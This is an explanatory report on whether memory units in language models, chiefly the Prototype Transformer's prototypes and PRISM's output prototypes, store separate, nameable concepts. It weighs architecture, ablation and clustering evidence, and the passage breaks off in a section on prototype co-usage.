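# Do individual memory units in language models form separate concept hubs?

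## Memory units, concepts and what it means to be disentangled

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers called parameters. Nobody sets these numbers by hand, so researchers who want to know how a model reaches its predictions have to look inside it for parts that a person can interpret. One candidate is the memory unit, a learned component that stores or gathers information and that the model addresses by similarity. The question is whether each unit holds one concept, such as "women" or "New Zealand", separately from the others.

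In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) present ProtoT, a language model built around memory units that they call prototypes. They conclude that these "can largely be treated as separate, disentangled concept hubs", and later describe them as "specific and interacting semantic hubs". They also warn that some prototypes remain polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

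### How a language model predicts text

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (16,000 tokens in ProtoT). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the first season of the", a well-trained model should give "show" a higher probability than "Tuesday". Training uses a large body of text to adjust the model's parameters so that the tokens that came next in the text get higher probabilities.

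Each token position has a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in ProtoT's largest version). The vector starts as a representation of the token itself, and a stack of layers then changes it by addition. The state after a layer equals the state before it plus the outputs of the layer's attention and feed-forward parts (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every part of the model reads from the stream and adds to it, so later layers can use what an early layer wrote. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix that gives each vocabulary token a score (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one.

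The transformer, the standard language model design, has both attention and feed-forward parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes attention as the part that moves and combines information across positions. The feed-forward part transforms the information at each position separately, often retrieving facts. ProtoT keeps the layers and the feed-forward parts but replaces attention with prototypes.

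A unit in any of these parts has an activation at each position, a number that measures how strongly it responds there. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, counted a feed-forward unit as active when its activation was above zero, and found that a typical piece of text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer. ProtoT has no such cutoff, because softmax divides a total weight of one for each token among a layer's 32 prototypes and always gives each prototype some weight. Every prototype is therefore always slightly active, and Yordanov and colleagues rank passages by how strongly they activate it. The highest-ranked passages are a unit's top-activating examples, which people use to guess what the unit stands for. In machine labelling, a language model makes the guess and scores how well it fits.

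### What counts as a memory unit

A ProtoT prototype is a learned vector that the model compares with the vector at each token. Their similarity sets a weight, the write gate, which controls how much of that token's information enters a running average of past context. This average is the prototype's channel, and a read gate controls how much of it reaches later tokens. A prototype that matches words about women does not by itself restrict its channel to facts about womanhood, since the channel may hold anything the model has computed at those words.

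The feed-forward neuron is an older and far more common kind of memory unit. Geva and colleagues treat its input weights as a key and its output weights as a value. The layer multiplies the current state by the key and, if the result is positive, scales the value by that result and adds it to the output. In their example, one key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value favours "while" as the next word.

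A prototype can also sit in the output layer. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a model that compares the final state at each position with a bank of learned vectors, the prototypes. It keeps the few closest matches and rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of them, plus a remainder they don't capture. Each prototype raises and lowers the scores of a fixed set of tokens whenever it is active.

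In this report, a concept hub is a unit that gathers information about one nameable concept and passes it on to later computation. The term fits a ProtoT channel better than a feed-forward neuron or a PRISM prototype, because a ProtoT channel collects information from many earlier tokens. A feed-forward neuron adds the same stored vector each time, at varying strength, and a PRISM prototype acts at the end of the model, where little computation is left to use its output.

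### Concepts, and units that carry several

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. "Dog" and "words of praise" both qualify. A concept need not have a human name under this definition, so what looks like a jumble in a memory unit may be a single concept for which English has no word. The claim about ProtoT concerns only nameable concepts. Here, "theme" means the nameable concept that a human or machine reader finds in a unit's top-activating examples.

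Counting a key's themes takes judgement because its patterns can be related. Graduate students who annotated 160 keys for Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. One key responded to military text and also to text ending in "base" or "bases", which could count as two themes or as the single theme of military bases.

Superposition is one proposed reason why units carry several concepts. Under this hypothesis, a model stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can also become polysemantic for other reasons.

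If concepts lie along directions that span multiple neurons, researchers need a tool to find those directions, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that learns to approximate a model's internal state as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and either penalises or limits the number of features active at once. SAE features are approximations learned after the model is trained, whereas a neuron or a prototype is part of the model itself. SAE features are also not clearly easier to interpret. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same tests on SAE features and feed-forward neurons and found that SAE features had at most a small advantage.

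Researchers use ablation to test what a unit does, as distinct from what it responds to. They remove or scramble the unit, run the model again and compare the output with the original. Yordanov and colleagues either overwrite a prototype with random numbers or set the output of one of its gates to zero. If a prediction gets worse, it depended on the unit, but the unit may still carry the concept even if nothing changes, because models often have several ways to reach the same answer.

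Researchers commonly measure the side effects of an ablation in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in thirty would have a perplexity of 30. ProtoT's largest version reaches 29.5 on held-out text, against 25.8 for a conventional transformer with the same width and depth. A jump in perplexity after an ablation means that the unit did more than its label suggests. Unchanged perplexity is weaker evidence that the unit did only what its label suggests, because harm to a rare concept barely changes an average over all tokens.

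### Four claims in one

"Separate, disentangled concept hubs" that also interact bundles together four statements, and each can be true or false without the others.

The first is *one theme per unit*. A "women" unit satisfies it if it is active on text about women and on nothing unrelated. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, call this property modularity. It is the least controversial part of the idea. According to *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), all earlier approaches included modularity as a property that disentangled representations should have.

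*One unit per theme* is the reverse condition, which holds if everything about women sits in a single unit. The literature is divided on whether disentanglement requires this. Ridgeway and Mozer, who call the property compactness, argue against requiring it. A single number from 0 to 360 degrees is the most compact code for the orientation of an object in a picture, but it puts 359 degrees far from 1 degree although the two orientations are almost identical. Using the sine and cosine of the angle instead keeps them close. Ridgeway and Mozer add that forcing a network into the smallest possible code can trap training in a poor solution. By their standard, a model that spreads "women" over ten units can still be disentangled, but it is harder to call any of the ten a hub, and editing one leaves the other nine unchanged.

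*Clean removal* means that ablating the unit affects its theme and little else. An ablation with no side effects does not show clean removal if it also leaves the theme intact.

The last part of the claim, *sensible interaction*, is that units influence one another in ways that fit their themes. Yordanov and colleagues report that masking a "male" prototype raised the probability of "women" in some test sentences, which they interpret as competition between opposed concepts. This interpretation is plausible, but if the probability had fallen, the result could have been explained as two related concepts supporting each other. This part of the claim is meaningful only if someone predicts the direction of the effect beforehand, so it is the easiest of the four to satisfy by accident.

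A unit can be disentangled in some ways but not others. Suppose a unit's top-activating examples are passages about women mixed with dates such as "October 31, 2020". It fails one theme per unit, but if no other unit responds to women, it passes one unit per theme for "women". If removing it makes the model worse at predicting both "women" and dates, it also fails clean removal. But if a different unit also handles dates and keeps those predictions steady, removal hurts only "women", and the unit passes the removal test despite its mixed examples. Barez and colleagues would not call it polysemantic in that case, because their definition requires that changing the unit's activation influence behaviour tied to both concepts. It is still polysemantic in the looser sense used here, a unit that *responds* to several unrelated concepts. As for interaction, the effect of removing a "men" unit would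 be easy to make sense of if it made "women" more likely, but not if it made "October" more likely.

Such splits occur in real models. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined SAE features in two language models, using generated sentences with known values for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area). Most features responded to one concept, while each concept was spread over several features. Pushing a single feature far above its normal level often shifted several concepts at once. The effect of pushing two features together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interaction between features could not explain these shifts. Pushing a feature up is different from removing it, and SAE features are not prototypes. Still, the result shows that even if a unit's examples all share one concept, we cannot infer that removing the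 unit would affect only that concept.

### The views in dispute

There are three main views on whether memory units can meet these conditions. Yordanov and colleagues hold that the model's design is enough to separate concepts. They argue that if all information from earlier text must pass through a few channels, mixing unrelated meanings in one channel blurs them, so training pushes the channels to specialise. The second view is that a bottleneck is not enough, because many internal arrangements predict text equally well. Separation therefore has to be an explicit goal of training, as in PRISM, which adds training terms that tie each prototype to a neighbourhood of similar examples. The third view is that models naturally spread concepts over many units, so examining a single unit is usually not a good way to find a concept.

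ProtoT provides only limited evidence on this because its models are small by 2026 standards. The version whose prototypes Yordanov and colleagues labelled has 12 layers and was trained on a dataset of about 250 million tokens. They report 12.2 million parameters for a model with half the layers and half the width, so the larger one has fewer than 100 million. Barez and colleagues class models with under a billion parameters as small. PRISM has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens, 200 times the size of ProtoT's dataset.

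ProtoT also has few units, with 384 prototypes in all compared with 65,536 keys in the model that Geva and colleagues studied. English has words for far more than 384 concepts, so most concepts cannot have a prototype to themselves. They must share one, fall under a broader theme, or be represented elsewhere in the model, for instance in the feed-forward parts that ProtoT keeps.

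## How the Prototype Transformer routes text through its prototypes

ProtoT has 384 prototypes, 32 in each of its 12 layers. The large version has a width of 512 and reads up to 512 tokens at once. In each layer, the prototypes belong to the mixer, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The rest of the model follows LLaMA-3, a transformer from Meta that uses ordinary self-attention as its mixer. Self-attention keeps a record of every earlier token, while ProtoT's mixer keeps one running average per prototype, so its memory doesn't grow as it reads more tokens.

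Fixed-size memories predate ProtoT. *ABC* (2021) describes a family of mixers that write all past tokens into a set number of slots. Each token has a "control vector" that determines how much of it goes into each slot. In ProtoT, the write gate determines these amounts.

### The write gate

When a token arrives, the write gate compares its vector xⱼ with each of the layer's 32 prototype vectors. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results, which gives a large total when the vectors point the same way. Softmax then turns the 32 totals into weights:

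wⱼₖ = exp(xⱼ · Pₖ / τ) / Σₘ exp(xⱼ · Pₘ / τ)

Here Pₖ is prototype k, and wⱼₖ is the share of token j that goes into channel k. The temperature τ is learned, and higher values make the weights more even. A token's 32 weights add up to one, so a larger share for a "women" prototype leaves less for the other 31.

Within a layer, ProtoT's gate depends only on the token, so a token that matches a prototype goes into that prototype's channel even if the channel is full of unrelated information. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) presents a mixer whose router also uses what each memory already holds.

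### The running average and its half-life

The mixer does not store xⱼ itself. It first computes a value, V(xⱼ), which has 256 numbers, half the model's width. In the first two layers a small convolution then blends each value with those of the four tokens before it, so a value written at "women" there also carries something of the preceding words. When the model reaches token i, channel k holds a weighted average of the earlier values:

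cᵢₖ = (Σ βₖ^(i−j) wⱼₖ V(xⱼ)) / (Σ βₖ^(i−j) wⱼₖ)

Both sums run over all earlier tokens (j < i). The decay βₖ lies between 0 and 1, and the model learns a separate one for each prototype. With every step back in the text, a token counts for βₖ times as much as it would have one step later. Yordanov and colleagues convert the decay into a half-life, the number of tokens after which a contribution has shrunk by half:

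half-life = −ln 2 / ln βₖ

A decay of 0.5 gives a half-life of one token, and 0.95 gives about 13.5. Three quarters of the prototypes have half-lives of 13.4 tokens or less. At a half-life of 13.4, a token 50 positions back counts for about 8% as much as the latest one if both had the same write weight. Information can still travel further because later layers can pass on what earlier layers gathered.

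Yordanov and colleagues expected prototypes with short half-lives to handle local features such as punctuation and function words. They measured how often the same tokens recur among a prototype's strongest activations. In the quarter of prototypes with the shortest half-lives, 41% of those tokens were repeats, compared with 27% in the quarter with the longest. The relationship is weak, since the third quarter had 40% and the rank correlation over all prototypes was only −0.22.

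A very short half-life can weaken the link between a prototype and its channel. One prototype in layer 8 has a half-life of 0.14 tokens, so at equal write weights the token before last counts for about 1/140 as much as the last one. Its channel holds little more than the latest token's value, even when that token doesn't resemble the prototype. The top-activating examples for such a prototype could share a clear theme while its channel carried something else most of the time.

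### The read gate and the alpha gate

The read gate uses the same prototypes as the write gate, but it first passes the current token through a learned linear map, W, and has its own temperature:

rᵢₖ = exp(W(xᵢ) · Pₖ / τ′) / Σₘ exp(W(xᵢ) · Pₘ / τ′)

Without W, a token could read only from the channels that it writes to. With it, "pregnant" can write mainly into one channel and read mainly from another. The mixer adds up the channels in proportion to their read weights, maps the result back to 512 numbers with another linear map, U, and adds it to the residual stream:

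new xᵢ = xᵢ + α U(Σₖ rᵢₖ cᵢₖ)

The alpha gate, α, is a single learned number per layer that scales the mixer's whole output. It starts at 1. Yordanov and colleagues included it mainly for debugging, because if α drops quickly during training, the layer is making little use of its mixer.

A token cannot read its own value, because the averages stop one position before it. At that position, the token is used to help predict the next one, as the gates show. In one example, the read gate for a prototype peaks at "fall" and the write gate peaks at the following word, "protection". Yordanov and colleagues found the same order across the prototypes' top-activating passages. They call it "predict-and-consolidate", in which the model first reads from the channel that is likely to matter for the next word, then writes that word into it.

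### A worked example

In a simple example, a mixer has two channels, each with a decay of 0.5, and its values are single numbers. Three tokens have already passed, with values 1, 0 and −1. Their write weights are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for channel 1, and the remaining 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for channel 2. At the fourth token, the first token is three steps back, so its decay factor is 0.125. The decay factors for the second and third tokens are 0.25 and 0.5.

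Channel 1: (0.125 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 1) / (0.125 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0625 / 0.2875 ≈ 0.22

Channel 2: (0.125 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 1) / (0.125 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = −0.4375 / 0.5875 ≈ −0.74

Channel 1 received nine times as much of the first token as of the third, but decay gives the more recent third token extra weight, which lowers the channel's average. Without decay, the channels would hold 0.53 and −0.53. If the fourth token reads 90% from channel 1 and 10% from channel 2, it gets 0.9 × 0.22 − 0.1 × 0.74, or about 0.12.

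If all three write weights to channel 1 were ten times smaller, the channel would still hold 0.22, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink together. Yordanov and colleagues call this division mass normalisation, and it lowers perplexity in a small version of the model from 97.7 to 94.5. But it also means that the size of a channel's contents doesn't show how well the text matched its prototype. In a passage about volcanoes, every token may have a tiny write weight for the "women" channel, and the channel will still hold a full-strength average of volcano words. Later tokens can give it a low read weight, but the channel is a hub for "women" only in texts where words about women supply most of the write weight.

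### Relatives of the design

Self-attention compares each token with every earlier token and can retrieve information from exactly one of them. The computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length, while ProtoT's grows in proportion to length, but ProtoT can retrieve only averages.

Slot Attention resembles ProtoT more closely. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues designed it to find the objects in an image (*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, 2020). Its slots also compete through a softmax and take weighted averages of the input, but they start from random vectors and adjust to each new image over several rounds, so any slot can end up representing any object. Locatello and colleagues consider this an advantage because slots that specialise in one type of object might generalise worse. Competition alone therefore does not tie a unit to a concept. ProtoT's prototypes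 can develop lasting themes because their vectors stay the same from one text to the next.

*Perceiver* (2021) also compresses a long input into a small set of vectors, but then passes them through a deep transformer in which they exchange information. ProtoT's channels never exchange information directly. A "male" prototype, for example, can affect a "female" one only by taking a larger share of a token's write or read weight, or by adding something to the residual stream that a later layer reads.

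### Why a bottleneck might separate concepts

Yordanov and colleagues think prototypes take on nameable concepts probably because the number of channels is limited. In their summary for a general audience, they compare prototypes to "shared concept channels".

Suppose that tokens about women and tokens about volcanoes write into the same channel. The channel averages their values, which cancel if they point in opposite directions. Even if they don't cancel, a later token can only turn the whole channel up or down, so it can't receive the information about women without the information about volcanoes. This makes predictions worse, so training moves the prototypes so that related tokens share a channel. *When Slots Compete* (2026) makes a similar point about Slot Attention, which it describes as a learned version of soft k-means, a method that sorts data points into clusters around a set of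 centres. Competition through the softmax also encourages the slots to specialise.

Research on other models with fixed-size memories supports the premise that mixing stored items harms recall. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) calls this interference the central failure of simple linear attention, which needs less computation than self-attention and keeps a single running memory. As the memory fills up, retrieving one item also brings back parts of unrelated ones. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoM*, tried to reduce interference by giving a model four separate memories. A router sends each token to two of them and leaves the others unchanged. On six tests of recalling details from a text, their model with 24 layers and a width of 2,048 averaged 36.0, against 32.3 for a model that used the same updating rule with a single memory. Splitting the memory also made it larger, so the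 improvement may not be due entirely to separation.

Neither result shows that the separated memories hold nameable concepts. On the simplest reading, ProtoT's bottleneck encourages the model to group information that later tokens need at the same time. These groups may match concepts such as "women", but they could equally be collections of whatever information tends to matter after a comma.

### Where the argument is weak

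Two concepts can share a channel without blurring together if they use different directions in its 256 numbers. For example, if "women" is (1, 0) and "volcanoes" is (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the next part of the model can still recover both. A channel's 256 numbers allow 256 directions at right angles to one another, and many more that overlap slightly. A later token still cannot read one direction without the other, but U and the feed-forward part can suppress whichever is not needed.

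In experiments by Yordanov and colleagues, adding channels helped only a little, whereas it should help a great deal if unrelated concepts were crowding one another out. In a model with 6 layers and a width of 256, going from 16 to 32 prototypes per layer lowered perplexity from 95.9 to 94.0, and doubling again lowered it only to 93.5. Longer texts put more strain on the channels, but even at 2,048 tokens, 64 prototypes gave a perplexity of 80.5, compared with 81.9 for 32. Doubling the width lowered it to 73.0, and Yordanov and colleagues conclude that width is the tightest constraint. Doubling the width also enlarges every other part of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wider channels. But at 256 tokens the wider model was worse (97.2 against 90.5), so its advantage comes with longer contexts. These results suggest that ProtoT benefits more from fitting more information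 into each channel than from having more channels to keep concepts apart.

Two themes can also share a channel with almost no blurring if they rarely appear close together. The average covers a single text and, with a half-life of 13 tokens, mostly reflects the last few dozen words. A prototype that responds to both "women" and "October 31, 2020" therefore blurs them only where they occur near each other. The bottleneck puts pressure on the model to separate concepts that appear together, such as "women" and "men", but hardly any to separate concepts from different kinds of text.

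When concepts have to share a channel, it may be best to store a blend of them. *ARM* (2026) analyses a model with fewer memory slots than tokens, where several values must go into one slot before it is clear which will be needed, and shows that a weighted combination of the values is then optimal. For instance, if there is a 70% chance that the model will need value A and a 30% chance that it will need B, the single vector with the smallest expected squared error is 0.7A + 0.3B. With 32 channels per layer, too few for each concept to have its own, training might therefore settle on well-chosen mixtures.

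Another problem is that a token that resembles no prototype still has to write its full weight somewhere. Function words seem to have their own prototypes, since Yordanov and colleagues describe prototypes for stop words and punctuation. Rare themes aren't guaranteed one, so their tokens go wherever the match is closest, even if it is poor. The read gate has the same constraint. Even when earlier text is irrelevant to a token, the token has to spread a full unit of read weight over the channels. Some channels may therefore collect tokens that fit nowhere else, and their top-activating examples could mix unrelated themes.

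Other designs explicitly push memory units to specialize. *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) lets each token update only a few rows of its memory, chosen by a softmax classifier, and adds a training objective that balances the use of the rows. The information within each row is similar, and the rows differ clearly from one another. ProtoT has neither the hard limit on updates nor the balancing objective. Du and colleagues added a shared memory that receives every token, which provides an obvious place for information that fits nowhere else.

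### Ways around the channels

The bottleneck applies only to information that moves between tokens. A token's own information, and anything it has already received from earlier text, stays in the residual stream, where the feed-forward layers can process it without using a channel. In the large model, these layers have about 1,400 units each, or more than 16,000 in total, compared with 384 prototypes. A model could detect in its feed-forward layers that a passage is about women and use the channels only to send the result on, perhaps in a channel whose prototype matches something else.

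In one experiment, Yordanov and colleagues tested how much the model's predictions depend on the routing. They took 3,500 pairs of sentences with the same meaning but a small change in wording, such as a synonym or a typo. For each pair, they measured the difference between the model's next-token predictions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. They then made the model process the second sentence with the read and write weights from the first. If differences in routing had caused the differences in prediction, this should have brought the predictions much closer together.

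Forcing the routing to be identical reduced the divergence between predictions only from 0.113 to 0.109 for synonyms and from 0.417 to 0.415 for abbreviations. The divergence fell more for typos (0.208 to 0.186) and punctuation (0.398 to 0.322). Yordanov and colleagues conclude that prototypes contribute to the model's stability, since the forced routing reduced the divergence in more than half of the pairs for five of the seven kinds of change. The averages suggest that this contribution is modest, because most of the difference between the predictions remained when the routing was identical. The remaining difference must have come through the values that the tokens wrote or from outside the channels.

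### The collapse in the first layer

The first layer, layer 0, did not specialise without help. In early versions of ProtoT its routing collapsed: a few prototypes received much of the weight, and the alpha gate dropped as the model learned to do without the mixer. To fix this, Yordanov and colleagues gave the layer's read and write gates the same weights, raised its starting temperature from 1 to 3, and added the convolution that blends neighbouring values, which they also used in the second layer. They then trained five 6-layer models to see what each fix contributed.

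| Version of layer 0 | Perplexity | Alpha gate | Gini coefficient | Top-1 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fixes | 133.3 | 0.672 | 0.034 | 0.079 |
| Separate read and write weights | 133.4 | 0.658 | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| Starting temperature of 1 | 133.6 | 0.653 | 0.035 | 0.088 |
| No convolution | 145.7 | 0.354 | 0.097 | 0.177 |
| None of the fixes | 149.9 | 0.261 | 0.243 | 0.373 |

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally weight is spread across the prototypes, and is zero when all of them receive the same weight. The convolution clearly matters most. Removing either of the other fixes alone changes perplexity by 0.3 points or less, which is too little to interpret when each version had only one training run. Yordanov and colleagues describe the higher temperature as "sharper", but their formula divides by the temperature, so a value of 3 makes the weights more even. Consistent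 with this, the top-1 weight rises from 7.9% to 8.8% with a starting temperature of 1.

According to Yordanov and colleagues, a single prototype took 37% of the weight when all the fixes were off. That is hard to reconcile with the Gini coefficient of 0.24 they measured, because if one of the 32 prototypes had 37% of the total weight, the coefficient would be at least 0.34. The 37% is more likely the average weight on each token's strongest prototype, which can differ between tokens. The weight was still far less evenly distributed than in the model with the fixes.

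On this reading, the repaired layer has the opposite problem. A token's strongest prototype gets about 8% of its weight, compared with 3% under an even split. Suppose that one token about women writes 8% into a "women" channel and ten other tokens write 3% each. Ignoring decay, the matching token supplies only about a fifth of the channel's average. Layer-0 channels would then mix information from many unrelated tokens, even if their prototypes had clear themes. Yordanov and colleagues show, using several measures of how concentrated the activations are, that deeper layers are more selective.

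All five versions had the same 32-channel bottleneck and training goal, but in two of them the model largely reduced the mixer's contribution instead of sorting its contents. A bottleneck alone is therefore not enough to produce separation, at least in the first layer, where tokens do not yet carry any context. Good design could still be enough, because none of the fixes directly rewards separation, but it took trial and error to find a design in which the prototypes stayed in use.

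### What the design costs

Yordanov and colleagues compared the large ProtoT with three models of the same depth and width, trained on the same data: a LLaMA-style transformer, Mamba, and DeltaNet. Mamba carries a compressed state from token to token. DeltaNet is a form of linear attention that corrects what is already in its memory before adding to it.

| Model | Perplexity, large version | Average score on GLUE |
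|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 25.8 | 71.6 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 |
| ProtoT | 29.5 | 67.6 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 |

GLUE is a set of nine tests of language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. ProtoT's perplexity is 14% higher than LLaMA's, and the two models differ only in their mixers, so the channels lose information that would have helped prediction. The gap was 15% in the small versions, so it barely changed as the models and the dataset grew. Mamba's lead is more impressive than it looks in the table, because at the small size, where parameter counts are available, it had 6.7 million parameters compared with ProtoT's 12.2 million.

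The perplexity gap between ProtoT and LLaMA widens with longer texts. In the small versions, going from 256 to 2,048 tokens of context lowered LLaMA's perplexity from 78.7 to 63.6 but ProtoT's only from 90.5 to 81.9, and ProtoT was slightly better at 1,024 tokens than at 2,048. But ProtoT runs at about the same speed as LLaMA at 32,768 tokens and more than three times as fast at 131,072, although DeltaNet is 14 times faster than ProtoT at that length.

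## The case that separation must be trained for

Many internal arrangements predict text equally well, so Ley and colleagues add training terms that favour the one they want. For example, one model might have a unit for "women" and another for dates, while a second model mixes both themes across two units, and the two models could still produce identical probabilities for every token.

Much of the evidence for this view comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds language models to be interpretable and so has a stake in the view. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, co-wrote the papers on the company's two designs, PRISM and Steerling.

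### How PRISM makes a prediction

PRISM changes only the step that turns the final state z into token scores, which in an ordinary transformer is a multiplication by an output matrix W. It first compares z with each prototype pᵢ using cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cᵢ = (z · pᵢ) / (|z| |pᵢ|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. PRISM sets negative similarities to zero, keeps the k largest and drops the rest. The similarities it keeps are the activations aᵢ. It then rebuilds the state from the chosen prototypes and records what they missed as a leftover, r:

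ẑ = Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢ, and r = z − ẑ

Since multiplying by W is a linear operation, the token scores split in the same way:

scores = W r + Σᵢ aᵢ (W pᵢ)

Ley and colleagues call the term W pᵢ the prototype's signature. It is a fixed list with one number for every token in the vocabulary. If a signature has a 4 for "love" and the prototype's activation is 0.5, the prototype adds 2 to the score of "love".

The rebuilt state and the leftover add up to exactly z, so the scores are the same as those an ordinary model would compute from z. The leftover carries anything PRISM's prototypes miss, so the prototypes are not a bottleneck like ProtoT's channels. If PRISM's prototypes separate concepts, it is because of how Ley and colleagues train them. We therefore can't tell from PRISM whether a real bottleneck would have been enough to separate concepts. Ley and colleagues also use "prototype" in its older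 sense of a typical example of a group, and point out that ProtoT's prototypes are communication channels.

### The two clustering terms

Training minimises a sum of four terms:

L = L_CE + λ_rec L_rec − λ₁ R₁ − λ₂ R₂

L_CE is the usual penalty for poor predictions, and L_rec is the average squared length of the leftover, which pushes the prototypes to account for as much of each state as possible. The λs set how much each of the other terms counts. With only L_CE and L_rec, the prototypes would form a dictionary much like that of an SAE. R₁ and R₂ are the clustering terms:

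R₁ = (1/K) Σᵢ maxₜ aₜᵢ

R₂ = (1/N) Σₜ maxᵢ aₜᵢ

Here K is the number of prototypes, N is the number of token positions in the current batch of text, and aₜᵢ is the activation of prototype i at position t. R₁ takes each prototype's closest match among the tokens, so raising it pulls every prototype towards a state that occurs in the batch. R₂ takes each token's closest match among the prototypes, so raising it pulls the states into groups around the prototypes. The states can move because training changes the rest of the model as well as the prototypes.

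Neither term refers to concepts, but geometry gives a reason to expect each prototype to have a single theme. States that closely match the same prototype must also resemble each other. If two states each have a similarity of 0.87 with it, their similarity with each other is at least 2 × 0.87² − 1, or about 0.51, whereas two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity near zero. But if they each have a similarity of only 0.5 with the prototype, they can point in largely opposite directions, so a prototype's weaker activations may come from unrelated text.

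The model turns final states directly into token scores, so similar final states lead to similar predictions. PRISM's prototypes therefore group passages by what is likely to come next, which only sometimes matches grouping them by topic.

### One prediction taken apart

Ley and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. The model has 1,024 prototypes, of which at most 16 are active at a time. In one story, a boy called Timmy learns that broken things can be mended, and the text stops after the words "fixed with a little". The model considers "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience" all likely to come next.

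Four of the active prototypes explain much of this. Prototype 605 responds to a stock phrase and raises "bit", as in "a little bit". Prototype 76 concerns practical action and raises "help", "work" and "fix". Prototype 884 raises words for gentler ways to repair something, such as "love", "care", "effort" and "creativity". Prototype 497 concerns social support and raises "help", "love" and "patience". The other twelve prototypes and the leftover also contribute.

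The example shows that one can read a PRISM prediction directly, but that the model is far from having one unit per theme. "Help" gets its score mainly from two prototypes, and two also support "love". Prototype 605 has a clear role, but "a little bit" is a common English phrase rather than a concept like "women". Prototype 884 could count as one theme or several, depending on whether "kindness" and "creativity" belong together outside stories about broken toys.

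### What clustering changes

Ley and colleagues trained versions of the TinyStories model with different values of λ₁ and λ₂ to isolate the effect of the clustering terms. They measured prototype coverage, the average similarity between each prototype and the closest state in held-out text. They also recorded the correct next token's rank in the signatures of the active prototypes, giving more weight to the prototypes that contribute most to that token. A low weighted rank means those prototypes specifically favour the token.

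| Clustering | Loss | Prototype coverage | Weighted rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2435 | 0.179 | 61.6 |
| Mild | 1.2448 | 0.942 | 12.8 |
| Standard | 1.2513 | 0.987 | 15.4 |
| Strong | 1.2734 | 0.997 | 11.7 |

Perplexity rises by less than 1%, from 3.47 with no clustering to 3.49 at the standard setting. Two models can therefore predict almost equally well and have very different prototypes, as the argument for separate training terms assumes.

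The jump in coverage shows that the training worked as intended, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because R₁ rewards exactly what coverage measures. The drop in weighted rank from 61.6 to 15.4 is stronger evidence, because nothing in training directly rewards a low weighted rank. In a passage about a yummy cake, the prototype that contributes most favours "tiger", "gorilla", "child" and "dancer" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry", "batter" and "dessert" with it.

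Clustering does not remove every mixed prototype. With the standard setting of 16 active prototypes, the top prototype in a passage about a dragon favours "story", "bird", "and", "new" and "cat", and the weighted rank is 360. Allowing only 8 active prototypes replaces it with one for "dragon", "knight" and "sword", and the rank falls to 6.7. Over all the test text, 8 active prototypes give an average rank of 5.3, while 32 give 44.3, close to the result without clustering. The model therefore needs both clustering and a strict limit on how many prototypes it can combine. Increasing the total number of prototypes from 1,024 to 4,096 helps less, lowering the rank from 15.4 to 8.1 but reducing coverage to 0.823.

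Another test measures how often two random tokens have no active prototype in common. This is true of only 6.6% of pairs without clustering and 26.8% with it, which is a clear improvement but far from a clean division. If each token drew 16 of the 1,024 prototypes at random, about 78% of pairs would have none in common, so a limited set of prototypes must still be active on a large part of the text.

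More encouragingly, shared prototypes now carry information about similarity. With clustering, tokens with similar final states share a prototype 1.365 times as often as random pairs do. Since 73.2% of random pairs already share one, practically all similar pairs do. Without clustering, the ratio is 1.006, so a shared prototype is almost no evidence that two tokens have similar states.

Even after clustering, removing the leftover raises the loss by 0.636, which nearly doubles the perplexity. Removing the prototypes raises the loss by 8.08, so the model's predictions depend mostly on them. Without clustering, removing them raises the loss almost as much (7.92), so a unit's importance to the model doesn't show that it has a single theme.

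### When a hub is a sign of entanglement

Ley and colleagues also measured how often prototypes work together. Their co-usage matrix has a row and a column for every prototype, and each entry adds up the product of two activations over all token positions:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₜ aₜᵢ aₜⱼ

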